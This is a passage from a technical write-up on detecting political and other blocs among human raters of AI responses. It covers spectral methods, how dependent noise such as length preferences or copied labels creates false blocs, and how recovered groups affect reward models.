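Another check is to look for the same split again inside each recovered group, using new comparisons. If opinion follows a bell curve, 36% of the variance in raters' positions remains within the two halves. If there are two blocs and the method has sorted everyone correctly, none remains. But if there are two blocs and the method misplaces 10% of the raters in each group, 4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 36% remains, the same as for a bell curve, so this check works only when errors are rare.

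A developer can also hide some labels and predict them twice, once with every x_i restricted to +1 or −1 and once with each free to take any value. If the raters lie on a gradient, the unrestricted version should predict clearly better. It may also predict somewhat better when there are two real blocs but some members are more careless than others, because a careless rater looks like a moderate one.

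### Where the neutral point lies

On a gradient, the dividing line between the groups depends on which position counts as neutral. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, prove that ratings alone can't settle this, and that the estimated quality of each note depends on the answer. In the notation of the bloc model, the reason is that

a_k + x_i b_k = (a_k + γ b_k) + (x_i − γ) b_k

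for any number γ. Moving every rater by γ and adjusting every a_k to match leaves all the expected ratings unchanged.

In their example, note A leans left (−1) and has a quality of 0.8, and note B leans right (+1) and has a quality of 0.6. If we treat a reviewer at position +1 as neutral, A's quality becomes −0.2 and B's becomes 1.6, so B now ranks higher even though every reviewer's ratings are unchanged. For any two notes with different leanings, some choice of neutral position reverses their order, so ratings alone cannot determine the correct order.

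In practice, the penalty in the Community Notes formula determines the neutral point. Gamba and colleagues show that the penalty puts it somewhere between the true neutral point and the average reviewer. If the average reviewer leans right, right-leaning notes appear better than they are. Assuming that the formula describes ratings correctly and that quality is unrelated to leaning, it is certain to recover the true order of the notes only if the average reviewer is neutral. In simulations with 101 reviewers and 100 notes, the estimated neutral point followed the average reviewer roughly as predicted. When the researchers generated ratings from two other plausible formulas, a neutral average reviewer was no longer enough to guarantee the true order.

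The paper suggests three remedies. Experts could label some examples, which would set the neutral point at the experts' view. The platform could look for signs of quality in the notes, such as cited sources. Or it could require strong approval from both sides. This favours notes with little leaning, and their estimated quality hardly depends on γ.

The two-bloc model only appears to avoid this problem. It requires x_i − γ to be +1 or −1 for every rater, which places the neutral point halfway between the blocs. If one bloc's average label on a comparison is 0.9 and the other's is −0.1, the shared lean is 0.4, whatever the size of the blocs. If the first bloc makes up 80% of raters, the pooled average is 0.7. The developer would need some other reason to treat either number as the quality of the response with politics removed. If the camps are well separated, though, the gap between them at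 least makes it possible to tell which raters belong to which camp.

### Splits among people who rate AI output

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) is the study closest to both Community Notes and AI responses. Li and Bakker built a language-model system that wrote 1,614 notes for X between November 2025 and January 2026. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. They classified raters as left, neutral or right from their positions on X's axis.

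In their regression, the average rating of an AI note is 0.85 on the left and 0.74 on the right. On the scale of signed labels, these are 0.70 and 0.48, so the shared lean (their mean) is 0.59 and the average bloc contrast (half their difference) is 0.11. Both sides mostly find AI notes helpful and rate them higher than human notes, by 0.095 on the left but only 0.012 on the right. Since X marks which notes are AI-written, some of the difference may reflect attitudes to AI rather than to what the notes say.

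The average contrast can hide a much stronger split, because notes that please the left cancel out notes that please the right. For the human notes in this study the average is only 0.03, although the typical contrast on Community Notes as a whole is about 0.43. Squaring the AI notes' average contrast of 0.11 therefore gives only a lower limit for B among those notes, about 0.012.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts related to gender. Conservatives rated the responses 27% to 28% higher than liberals did on sensitivity and emotional awareness. The researchers found no significant political difference on toxicity, helpfulness or stereotypical bias. If the percentages are changes in odds, as they normally are in this kind of regression,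 they correspond to a contrast of about 0.06 for yes-or-no verdicts that are otherwise evenly divided.

Even this may overstate how differently the two groups would choose between responses. The regression estimates one political gap for all responses together. If conservatives simply give every response higher marks, the gap disappears when they have to pick one of two. Agreement within each group was also low. On toxicity, it was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The data also can't be used to find blocs that cut across party lines. With five responses per person and about three people per response, a method could recover such blocs only if B exceeded 0.35.

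| What people rated | Groups | Bloc contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Community Notes, first axis | Inferred from ratings | 0.43 (typical size) |
| Community Notes, second axis | Inferred from ratings | 0.21 (typical size) |
| AI-written notes | Left and right, by position on X's axis | 0.11 (average) |
| Human-written notes on the same posts | Left and right, by position on X's axis | 0.03 (average) |
| Sensitivity and emotional awareness of chatbot responses | Conservatives and liberals | about 0.06 (average) |

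In the five-country survey behind Community Alignment, raters' preferences look more like a gradient than two camps. Zhang and colleagues scored participants on how secular or traditional their chosen responses were, and on how far those responses favoured self-expression over security. In every country the scores had a single peak near "balanced", although many people scored well to one side. One of the four options was always a balanced response, which gave people an easy way to stay in the middle. Scores were similar across countries, which the researchers suggest may be because the prompts were everyday and non-political.

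The survey can't rule out weaker camps. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned these two dimensions, or seven per dimension if they were evenly divided. With seven choices, a score between 0 and 1 has a standard error of about 0.15. Two camps whose averages lay on opposite sides of the middle, each less than 0.15 from it, would merge into one peak. A contrast of up to about 0.3 on the scale of signed labels could therefore go undetected.

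Two people can agree about which answer is further left and still prefer opposite ones, so studies of perceived political slant don't measure how far the parties differ in what they like. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports on 10,007 Americans who judged the slant of answers from 24 language models in head-to-head comparisons. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models lean towards the Democrats. In the bloc model, this agreement is a shared lean. According to Stanford GSB, users perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. When the researchers prompted the models to be neutral, Republicans in particular saw less slant.

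In a dataset such as MultiPref, λ would be 4.9 if the raters were as divided as those on Community Notes (B = 0.19), and the blocs would be easy to find. If B were 0.012, the lower limit from the AI-written notes, λ would be 0.3, and probably no algorithm could recover the blocs, however much computation it used.

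## Why human raters break the independent-noise assumption

An outlier eigenvalue is evidence of blocs only if the noise in the labels behaves as the theory assumes. The argument has three steps.

1. Given the blocs and the comparison, each label's randomness is unrelated to that of every other label.
2. Noise alone therefore produces eigenvalues only within a known range.
3. An eigenvalue above that range therefore means that the raters form blocs.

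Step 1 fails if raters share anything other than their bloc that affects their choices, such as a taste for long answers or use of the same AI assistant. It also fails if one rater's labels depend on each other. Steps 2 and 3 can then fail separately.

### One hundred raters and 400 comparisons

Suppose 100 raters all label the same 400 comparisons, with no shared lean. Divide the agreement matrix by 400 and leave the diagonal in, so that each rater's agreement with themselves is 1. If everyone tosses coins, the eigenvalues reach up to

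(1 + √(n/m))² = (1 + √(100/400))² = 2.25.

Now suppose the 400 comparisons are 200 comparisons, each shown in two slightly different wordings, and raters answer both versions alike. The raters are still independent of one another, but step 2 fails because each has given only 200 independent answers. The noise range then extends to 2.91, and about seven eigenvalues lie above 2.25, the limit given by the usual formula. A developer who relied on that formula would mistake them for signs of blocs.

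Step 3 can fail even when the range is correct. Suppose again that there are 400 distinct comparisons, and that the raters differ in three ways. Two equal political blocs have a contrast of ε = 0.08, so their members choose the response their bloc favours 54% of the time. Half of each bloc prefers long answers and the other half short ones, with ε = 0.2, so raters follow their taste in length 60% of the time. Among five of the raters, the labels of any two have a correlation of 0.2, so they agree on 60% of comparisons. This would happen if each of the five took 45% of their labels from the same AI assistant and tossed coins for the rest.

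Chen, Liu and Ma (2026), in *Orthogonal Approximate Message Passing Algorithms for Rectangular Spiked Matrix Models*, give a general condition for outliers in a table of this shape. With independent noise, a pattern of size s produces an outlier only if s exceeds √(n/m), which is 0.5 here. The outlier then appears at

(1 + s)(1 + n/(ms)).

For two equal blocs, s is nε². For g raters whose labels have correlation ρ, it is (g − 1)ρ.

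| Source of the pattern | Size s | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses only | 0 | up to 2.25 |
| Political blocs, ε = 0.08 | 0.64 | 2.28 |
| Five raters with correlation 0.2 | 0.80 | 2.36 |
| One person with two accounts and identical answers | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Taste for long or short answers, ε = 0.2 | 4.00 | 5.31 |

(The formula treats the variance of the noise as exactly 1. Allowing for the slightly smaller true variance gives 2.27 for the political blocs and 5.26 for length.)

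The leading eigenvector correctly sorts almost every rater by whether they prefer long or short answers. It predicts their politics no better than chance, because each of its two groups contains half of each political bloc. The method has worked correctly, since raters who like long answers and raters who like short ones are also blocs by the definition used so far, but the strongest division need not be the political one.

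The political eigenvalue is also too close to the edge of the noise to be convincing. In a table of this size, about one sample of pure noise in twenty exceeds 2.29. With ten times as many comparisons, the noise would end at 1.34 and the political eigenvalue would be clearly visible at 1.70, but the eigenvalues for the five raters (1.86) and length (5.03) would still be larger. Adding raters helps against a small clique, because a bloc's s grows with the size of the pool and the clique's does not. Beyond about 125 raters, the political pattern overtakes the five raters, but it never overtakes the length pattern, which grows just as fast.

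### Where the dependence comes from

A habit that all raters share equally does little harm because it only adds to the shared lean, which the method subtracts. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, human raters chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons, a shared lean of about 0.2 towards length. This lean would create a false political bloc only if it were much stronger in some raters than in others.

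Raters do seem to differ. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed the ratings that 1,396 PRISM participants gave to 29,347 responses. Participants differed stably in how much weight they gave to several features of a response, especially its length. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight, even in other conversations. The size of these differences is less clear because the median participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate an individual's weights well. Personal information improved the prediction of hidden choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 for a better model of the average rater. The ε of 0.2 in the example is therefore an assumption.

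Other stylistic features could have the same effect. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, lists a confident tone, emojis, opening words and reply speed as possible influences on votes.

Response order can create a false bloc if all raters see the two responses in the same order. Suppose half of the raters press the left button 60% of the time and the other half press the right button 60% of the time, regardless of the responses' content. Subtracting each comparison's mean does not remove this difference, and the eigenvalue is 5.31 again. Subtracting each rater's mean label does remove it. Randomising the order separately for each rater also works, because the habit then adds only independent noise.

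Instructions affect what raters attend to. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset in which raters explained their choices, 38.0% of explanations for code comparisons mentioned length, against 31.3% for general prompts. The paper attributes the difference to the code guidelines, which included an instruction to check for sufficient comments. This effect is harmless if all raters receive the same instructions, but if a developer hires raters through two agencies that train them differently, the agencies may show up as two blocs.

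Difficult comparisons produce more disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recruited 165 American crowd workers and found that they disagreed more on ambiguous texts. Difficulty alone doesn't violate the assumption, which concerns the randomness that remains once the comparison is given. The assumption fails when some raters handle difficulty better than others. Suppose the mean squared shared lean is 0.25, and half of the raters follow the lean 15% more strongly than average and the other half 15% less. Then B is 0.15² × 0.25 = 0.0056, just above the example table's threshold of 0.005. Careful and careless raters would form two blocs without disagreeing about which response is better.

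Fatigue can have a similar effect. If half the raters work through the list forwards and the other half backwards, each half is fresh on the comparisons where the other is tired. The fresh raters choose the better response more often. After the developer subtracts the mean, the two halves seem to hold opposite preferences, which switch direction in the middle of the list. Giving each rater a random order prevents this too. Slow drift is harder to prevent, because raters who joined in the same month may have learned the same standards from the same early examples.

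Copying has a large effect even on a small scale, as the person with two accounts shows. Copying from an AI system is probably more common now. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowd workers to mark the themes in quotations from community discussions, and showed some of them labels suggested by a language model. Those workers felt more confident and often took the suggestions, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. Other crowd workers use AI without saying so. According to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), countermeasures such as disabling copy and paste can reduce this but not eliminate it.

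If all raters followed the same assistant to the same extent, its preferences would become part of the shared lean. But if only half of the raters use it, for a share w of their answers, the split between users and non-users has B = w²/4. In the example table, this passes the threshold when w exceeds 14%. Raters who use different assistants could acquire opposite habits. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), one older model picked whichever text came first in 11% of its choices between film summaries, and another did so in 92% of its choices between product descriptions.

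### Inconsistent raters who err in the same direction

The bloc model assumes that careless raters label at random, so their labels average 0 and weaken every pattern equally. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found evidence against this in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured how consistently each person rated similar prompts, and the less consistent half gave ratings that were 13.2 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

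Part of this gap may come from the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 can't be very inconsistent, and someone who answers at random averages about 50, which lowers the mean if most prompts are plainly harmful. Whatever the cause, the inconsistent raters' answers lean in the same direction, so their errors do not cancel. If they are also more permissive when choosing between a refusal and an answer, a bloc method would separate them from the consistent raters, and the split would look like a disagreement about safety. Demographic and ideological variables explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not identify these raters from their profiles.

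The same paper shows how much one person's ratings of the same response can vary. Some PRISM participants rated an identical prompt and response more than once, and the researchers examined 44 of these cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers selected these 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so they do not show how common the problem is.

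*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling error by cause. Some error comes from the item, which may be ambiguous for everyone, and some from the rater, who may be strict or inexpert on every item. Situational error comes from distraction and fatigue, which vary from one occasion to the next. The paper also includes a term for pairs of raters who understand each other unusually well or badly. In the bloc model, situational error corresponds to independent noise, and the pair term is the closest counterpart of x_i x_j.

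The estimates of these parts come from 500 items in which four people judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their answers. Two months later, the same four people judged whether each label and explanation, including their own, made sense. The variation is measured on the log-odds scale.

| Source of variation in whether a judge accepted a label | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
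| The judge's general strictness | 1.08 |
| The item | 0.97 |
| The particular pair of labeller and judge | 0.48 |
| The labeller | 0.13 |

The variation between pairs means some people consistently accepted each other's reasoning more than their general strictness would predict. With only four people, this is weak evidence about raters in general, and the task was not a choice between chatbot responses. Chew and colleagues also warn against reading such a pattern as a difference in outlook. Two people may agree because they use the same shortcut, such as counting the words that both sentences share, because they learned from the same guidelines, or because they have similar levels of expertise. The statistics look the same in each case, so an eigenvector method could not distinguish between these causes.

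### Noise with structure but no direction

Mathematicians have extended the theory to one broad class of dependent noise, called rotationally invariant noise. Any symmetric noise matrix can be described by its eigenvalues, which measure how strong its patterns are, and its eigenvectors, which show which raters each pattern groups together. In rotationally invariant noise, the eigenvectors are uniformly random directions, independent of the eigenvalues, and the eigenvalues can follow almost any distribution. Dudeja, Liu and Ma (2024), in *Optimality of Approximate Message Passing Algorithms for Spiked Matrix Models*, describe this as a model of strong dependence with generic eigenvectors.

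An outlier eigenvalue still exists only if 1/λ is smaller than the average of 1/(z − w) over the noise eigenvalues w, where z is the upper edge of their distribution. This average is 1 for independent noise. A different eigenvalue distribution gives a different average, and so a different threshold, even if the noise has the same variance.

*Bayes-optimal limits in structured PCA, and how to reach them* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2022) studies a family in which the noise entries become more and more dependent. In the most structured case, the eigenvalues end at 1.73 instead of 2, and the average at the edge is 1.54. This lowers the threshold to 0.65, so dependence makes the blocs easier to find. An eigenvalue distribution with long, thin tails has the opposite effect. With a density proportional to (6 − w²)^(3/2), the variance is still 1 but the threshold rises to 1.84. A developer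 who calculates λ = 1.28 from the usual formula could therefore be well above or well below the true threshold.

AMP also has to change, because its correction term assumes independent noise. In each round, Dudeja and colleagues add a step that adjusts the eigenvalues of the data, giving less weight to those that noise could easily have produced. The usual step then pulls each rater's score towards −1 or +1. They prove that the best version of this algorithm has the lowest error among a broad class of iterative methods with the same number of rounds. Barbier and colleagues had shown that an earlier version of AMP for structured noise fell short of the best possible accuracy. Chen, Liu and Ma extended the improved algorithm to rectangular tables. Chen, Skerk and colleagues used the replica method from statistical physics to calculate the best accuracy that any method could reach on these tables.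 Their result is an unproven prediction, but it matches the algorithm's performance in the cases where the two should agree.

This theory suits dependence with no preferred direction among the raters. The comparisons with two wordings nearly meet this condition, because they widen the noise range without favouring any group of raters. They also weaken the signal. With only 200 distinct comparisons, λ for the political blocs falls from 1.28 to 0.9, and their outlier disappears.

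Shared human habits do have a preferred direction. A taste for length separates the same raters from the others on every comparison where the lengths differ. A random direction among 100 raters would hardly ever match that division, or put half of its weight on five people, as the eigenvector for the five correlated raters does. The theory's input would not reveal the problem either, because it is only the overall distribution of eigenvalues. A shared taste adds just one eigenvalue in a hundred, and that share shrinks to zero as the pool grows. Mathematically, such a taste is a second signal, and an algorithm designed for one signal will find whichever is stronger.

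### Robust methods and explicit models of bias

The semidefinite program gives every rater a unit vector, so a few raters cannot dominate the result as they can dominate an eigenvector. In the example, the five correlated raters form ten pairs, and each pair agrees on about 240 comparisons and disagrees on about 160, a difference of 80. Keeping the five together therefore adds about 800 to a split's score. The true political split gains about 12,700 on average from all 4,950 pairs, so the five raters should have little effect on the result.

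The semidefinite program is affected by the taste for length, which adds about 79,000 to the score of the split by preferred length. Fei and Chen's robustness guarantee does not apply here, because it covers only changes that strengthen the true groups, and a taste for length weakens them for half of the pairs. Two political allies who like different lengths have an expected agreement of 0.08² − 0.2² = −0.034 per comparison, so they disagree more often than they agree. Two opponents who like the same length have an expected agreement of +0.034. Fei and Chen cite earlier proofs that semidefinite programs also tolerate randomly missing entries and some hostile changes to the data, but a taste for length affects the whole pool, not just a few entries.

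Another remedy is to sort the comparisons before sorting the raters. Mandal, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral Clustering for Crowdsourcing with Inherently Distinct Task Types*, consider workers whose accuracy depends on whether a task is easy or hard. In their most extreme example, every worker is right more often than not on one type and wrong just as often on the other. If each worker has one weight for all tasks, no choice of weights makes the error rate of a weighted vote shrink towards zero as workers are added. With separate weights for each type, the error rate falls exponentially.

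Their algorithm builds a table of how similarly the workers answered each pair of tasks, then takes the table's leading eigenvector. Tasks with large entries in the eigenvector, positive or negative, go into the easy group and the rest into the hard group. The researchers prove that this sorts every task correctly if the number of workers is at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of tasks. On most of the public datasets they tried, sorting the tasks first improved the final labels.

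For preference raters, the types might be comparisons about politics and comparisons about style. Suppose the political contrast in the example is confined to 100 of the 400 comparisons. It must then be 0.16 in those 100 to give the same average, and searching them alone would double λ to 2.56. If the two responses in each of them are also about equally long, the taste for length won't affect raters' choices. The method of Mandal and colleagues still assumes that everyone answers everything and that workers answer independently, so it doesn't protect against copying.

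A developer can also build the suspected bias into the model. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study a platform that asks successive reviewers whether a label is correct. Suppose the label favours the longer response and the reviewers share a bias towards length. A platform that treats their approvals as independent evidence can then become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label, as the paper proves. Belief propagation adds up evidence in the same way and has the same weakness.

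Their remedy is to track the probability of each combination of two unknowns: whether the label is correct and whether a shared bias is present. Where bias made repeated reviews unreliable, this reduced the expected loss by 4.65% on average compared with tracking the two separately. In a similar model for blocs, each rater would have two hidden signs, one for politics and one for length. This works only for biases the developer has thought of, and the guarantees of Yang and colleagues also require knowing how strongly each bias affects the reviewers.

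### Tests for false blocs

Shuffling each comparison's labels among its raters is a useful first test but a weak one, because raters' preferences about length can raise the real eigenvalue above the shuffled range, just as copying can.

Shuffling can also give the wrong range when raters see each comparison in two wordings. If the developer shuffles each wording separately, a rater's two answers no longer match, and the shuffled eigenvalues end near 2.25 although the unshuffled noise reaches 2.91. Shuffling both answers together avoids this. Labels that come from one decision, such as a choice among four responses, also need to be shuffled together.

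A stricter version shuffles labels only among raters with similar habits. For example, a developer who has measured each rater's preference for response length could swap labels only between raters with the same preference. The shuffled data then keeps the length pattern, and the developer can check whether the second or third eigenvalue of the real data is still larger than the corresponding eigenvalue of the shuffled data.

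Predicting hidden labels guards against patterns that exist only in the data used to fit the model, but it does not show what a real pattern means. In the example, even if the developer knew which group every rater belonged to, taste in length would predict a hidden label correctly about 60% of the time and political bloc only about 52%. The political figure is low partly because 100 labels are often too few to show which response each bloc favours. Copied labels are also easy to predict. To catch copying, a developer can hide the labels of all the suspected raters on a comparison at once, so that one rater's label cannot be used to predict another's.

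A better way to identify a pattern is to check which topics it appears on. The two-axis study of Community Notes removed whole topics to check that its axes persisted. For preference labels, comparisons without political content make a useful contrast. A taste for length should divide the same raters on recipes and travel plans as on immigration. A political split should mostly disappear on recipes and travel plans, then reappear on political topics that the developer left out when sorting the raters. This test needs enough labels on each topic, and it will not separate politics from a preference that matters only in political answers, such as a dislike of cautious wording.

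Repeat labels show how much of a rater's behaviour is stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If every answer had been a two-way choice, the average product of a rater's two ±1 labels would be 0.36, with a standard error of about 0.11. The scale also included "about the same", which probably lowered the agreement.

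Repeating a question catches careless raters but not shared habits, because someone who likes long answers will probably choose the long one again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend three further consistency checks: rewording the question, changing the order of the responses, and asking about different items that involve the same value. They acknowledge that none of these detects people who interpret the instructions differently but consistently. If half of the raters take "helpful" to mean informative and the other half take it to mean emotionally supportive, both halves can pass every check. Detecting this split requires interviews or a closer analysis of which items divide the raters.

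One way to check whether an eigenvector depends on only a few raters is to scale its scores so that their squares add up to 1, then divide 1 by the sum of their fourth powers. The result is roughly the number of raters who contribute to the pattern. It is 100 if all 100 raters contribute equally and 1 if a single rater accounts for everything.

| Pattern in the example | Approximate number of raters who carry it |
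|---|---|
| Taste for long or short answers | 78 |
| Political blocs | 35 |
| Pure noise | 34 |
| Five correlated raters | 15 |

A count of 15 is a warning sign, but a count of 35 is not evidence of a bloc, because pure noise gives almost the same number. A more direct check is to remove the raters with the largest scores and repeat the calculation. Without the five correlated raters, their eigenvalue falls back within the range expected from noise, while the eigenvalue for length only falls from 5.31 to 5.10.

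If the developer can collect new labels, the most convincing test is to change the suspected cause. If that cause is length, the developer can rewrite the responses so that both in each pair are equally long, then show them to the same raters. If the old groups no longer disagree, the difference in length caused their disagreement.

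## What recovered blocs can and cannot do for a reward model

Once a developer has found two groups and ruled out copying and other spurious causes as far as possible, they can fit a separate reward model to each group's labels or choose each group's weight in a single model. Either way, any raters assigned to the wrong group will introduce errors into training.

### What misplaced raters cost

Suppose the blocs are equal in size and the method puts a random share d of each bloc's members in the wrong group. In the group meant for bloc +1, a share 1 − d of raters then have an expected label of a_k + b_k on comparison k, and a share d have an expected label of a_k − b_k. The group's average label is

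(1 − d)(a_k + b_k) + d(a_k − b_k) = a_k + (1 − 2d) b_k.

The other group's average is a_k − (1 − 2d) b_k. The shared lean is unaffected, but the measured contrast is 1 − 2d times the true contrast. The table uses the eigenvector's error rates for the case where comparisons far outnumber raters. Its last column shows the reward difference fitted to one group on a comparison where the blocs choose A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

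| λ | Raters in the wrong bloc | Contrast that remains | Fitted reward difference (true value 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 37% | 25% | 0.4 |
| 1.2 | 25% | 49% | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 13% | 74% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4% | 92% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 99.5% | 2.2 |

At λ = 1.2, half of the contrast is lost. The reward difference shrinks by about 60%, because moving a choice probability from 0.7 to 0.9 takes a large change in reward under the Bradley-Terry formula. A developer who knows d can correct the measured contrast by dividing it by 1 − 2d, but at λ = 1.2 this also doubles the sampling error. The factor 1 − 2d overstates the loss if most of the misplaced raters gave few labels, since they contribute little to the group's average.

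When blocs are unequal in size, errors in assigning raters distort the minority's recovered group more than the majority's. Suppose 10% of raters belong to the minority and the method misplaces 10% of each bloc. The recovered minority group then contains equal numbers of minority and majority raters, each making up 9% of all raters. Their opposed preferences cancel in the average label, leaving only the shared lean, so a reward model trained on this group learns nothing about the minority's distinct preferences. The recovered majority group keeps 98% of its contrast.

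### Using the same labels twice

Misplaced raters hide part of a real difference, but a developer can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose 200 raters label the same 200 comparisons by tossing coins. The eigenvector method still returns two groups, made up of raters who happened to agree. If the developer then uses the same labels to measure how much more raters agree within groups than between them, the apparent strength of the split is roughly

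B = (2/π) (2/√(nm) + 1/m).

The bracket comes from the largest noise eigenvalue, and the factor 2/π comes from rounding the eigenvector's scores to +1 and −1. Here B is about 0.0095, as if each group's members chose their side's response 55% of the time. This B is almost twice the recovery threshold of 0.005, so the coin tosses appear to have a λ of 1.9. The false λ is at least 1.27 for a table of any shape, and it increases with the number of raters per comparison.

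To prevent this, the developer can sort the raters into groups using one set of comparisons and measure the difference between the groups on another. Coin tosses on the second set are independent of the groups, so the expected B there is 0. The clustering method of Wu and colleagues separates its labels for the same reason. As with shuffling, reworded versions of a comparison should stay in the same set.

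Splitting the labels makes the blocs harder to find. Sorting raters on only half of the comparisons divides λ by √2, from 1.2 to 0.85, which is below the threshold. A better design divides the comparisons into ten parts, sorts raters on nine, measures the contrast on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been used once for measurement. λ then falls only to 1.14, and the share of misplaced raters rises from 25% to 29%. The developer has to match the group names between rounds, since they may swap.

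Group assignments from two separate halves of the data can also be used to estimate d. If both assignments have error rate d and their errors are independent, they agree on a share (1 − d)² + d² of raters. Agreement on 68% of raters, for example, implies that d is 20%. High agreement shows that the groups are stable, but they could still result from a shared taste for length.

### Reward models fitted to each group

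The largest reported gains from separate reward models come from simulated raters. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. Twenty preferred concise answers, 20 detailed ones, and 20 technical and formal ones. Each rater judged 15 to 18 of 20 prompts, giving 971 pairwise comparisons in total. The researchers clustered the raters by the length and content of the responses they had preferred. The clusters matched the true groups only moderately (0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Fitting one reward model per cluster still raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

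The pooled model was less accurate than chance, so it was an easy baseline to beat. The test set held a quarter of the raters, with about 240 comparisons between them, which gives each overall accuracy a standard error of about 3 points. Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the gap to a majority that outweighs two minorities, but they had assigned the same number of raters, 20, to each group. They also don't say whether they assigned the test raters to clusters using the same labels that the models then had to predict.

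Training separate reward models for groups of human raters improved predictions only slightly. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* used 21 people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The method learned 16 numbers to describe each person, split the people into two groups by the similarity of those numbers, and trained a reward model for each group. A single model trained on everyone's choices predicted 52.1% of test choices correctly, and the group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. Even if each figure came from 10,000 labels, the difference between two of them would have a standard error of about 0.7 points. The researchers don't report how well the single model did on each group separately, or whether they withheld the test labels when forming the groups.

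In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) started from known groups instead of recovering them. In one of their two datasets, they assigned each user one of five preference types. Three minority types had 5% of users each, and the two majority types had 25% and 60%.

| Reward model | Accuracy for minority types | Accuracy for majority types |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personalised for each user | 69.7% | 78.4% |
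| Personalised, then trained further on minority data only | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| Single model that learns from group-specific models | 74.5% | 78.7% |

The minority types often wanted the opposite of what the pooled model predicted. Further training on minority data fixed this but made the model much worse for everyone else. The last row shows the researchers' own method, which trains specialised models for the groups, then trains a single model to reproduce the reward differences that the relevant specialist assigns. The final model needs a user's identifier and past choices, but not the user's group. The result shows what a developer could gain if d were 0.

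Real minorities may provide too little data to train a specialist reward model. In simulations, *NUTMEG* (2025), a method for separating genuine disagreement from careless labelling, needed more labels per item as the minority shrank. If 10% of raters belong to the minority and each comparison gets three random raters, 73% of comparisons have no minority rater. A single person can supply enough data, however. In *TIGER* (2026), two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 research ideas, and the reward model trained on each one's ratings predicted that person's preferences better than models trained on anyone else's.

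In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice the benefit of a personalised model. They invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to chat with four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. After the first response, participants preferred the version fine-tuned to their own earlier ratings in 31.8% of trials, compared with 28.5% for a version trained on everyone's pooled ratings, 22.0% for the original model and 17.7% for a version given a written description of the participant. The gap between the top two was borderline significant, and it was not significant when participants ranked the models after longer conversations. Most of the gain over the original model therefore came from training on diverse ratings, without tailoring to individuals. The personalised version gave each participant an individual blend of shared components, so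 the experiment doesn't directly test two-bloc models.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant. The simulated participants reproduced the overall ranking of the models almost perfectly. But when they were shown a participant's real conversations, they identified that person's favourite in only 40.1% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. Simulated raters may therefore be adequate for measuring average preferences but are a poor guide to how people would divide into groups.

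### Methods that need no blocs

A developer who wants a fairer average, or a model that suits individuals, may not need to sort raters at all.

| Approach | Data required | Main assumption | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocs | Rater identifiers and shared comparisons | Two groups with independent noise | Who sides with whom |
| Sign estimator | Anonymous labels | Tastes are symmetric around the average | Order of responses by average reward |
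| Response times | Anonymous labels with times | Firm preferences produce fast choices, and everyone is equally cautious | Average reward |
| Adaptation from examples | A few labels from each new person, with times | Known features of a response determine its reward | The new person's preferences |
| Rater-specific scaling | Numerical scores with rater identifiers | Raters differ in how they use the scale | Each rater's likely scores |

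*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) addresses a flaw in standard training, which gives less weight to people with firm preferences. Under simplifying assumptions, each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over comparisons, where p is the probability that they choose the first response. This is 0.25 for an undecided person and about 0.01 for someone who is 99% sure. The sign estimator instead picks the reward function that most often ranks the chosen response first, without trying to match the size of the majority. If tastes are symmetric around the average, the response with the higher average reward gets more than half of the choices, so this method ranks the responses correctly.

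An 80:20 split lacks the symmetry of two equal blocs. If the minority feels much more strongly than the majority, both standard training and the sign estimator can favour the response with the lower average reward. The sign estimator's guaranteed error also shrinks slowly, as the inverse cube root of the number of labels.

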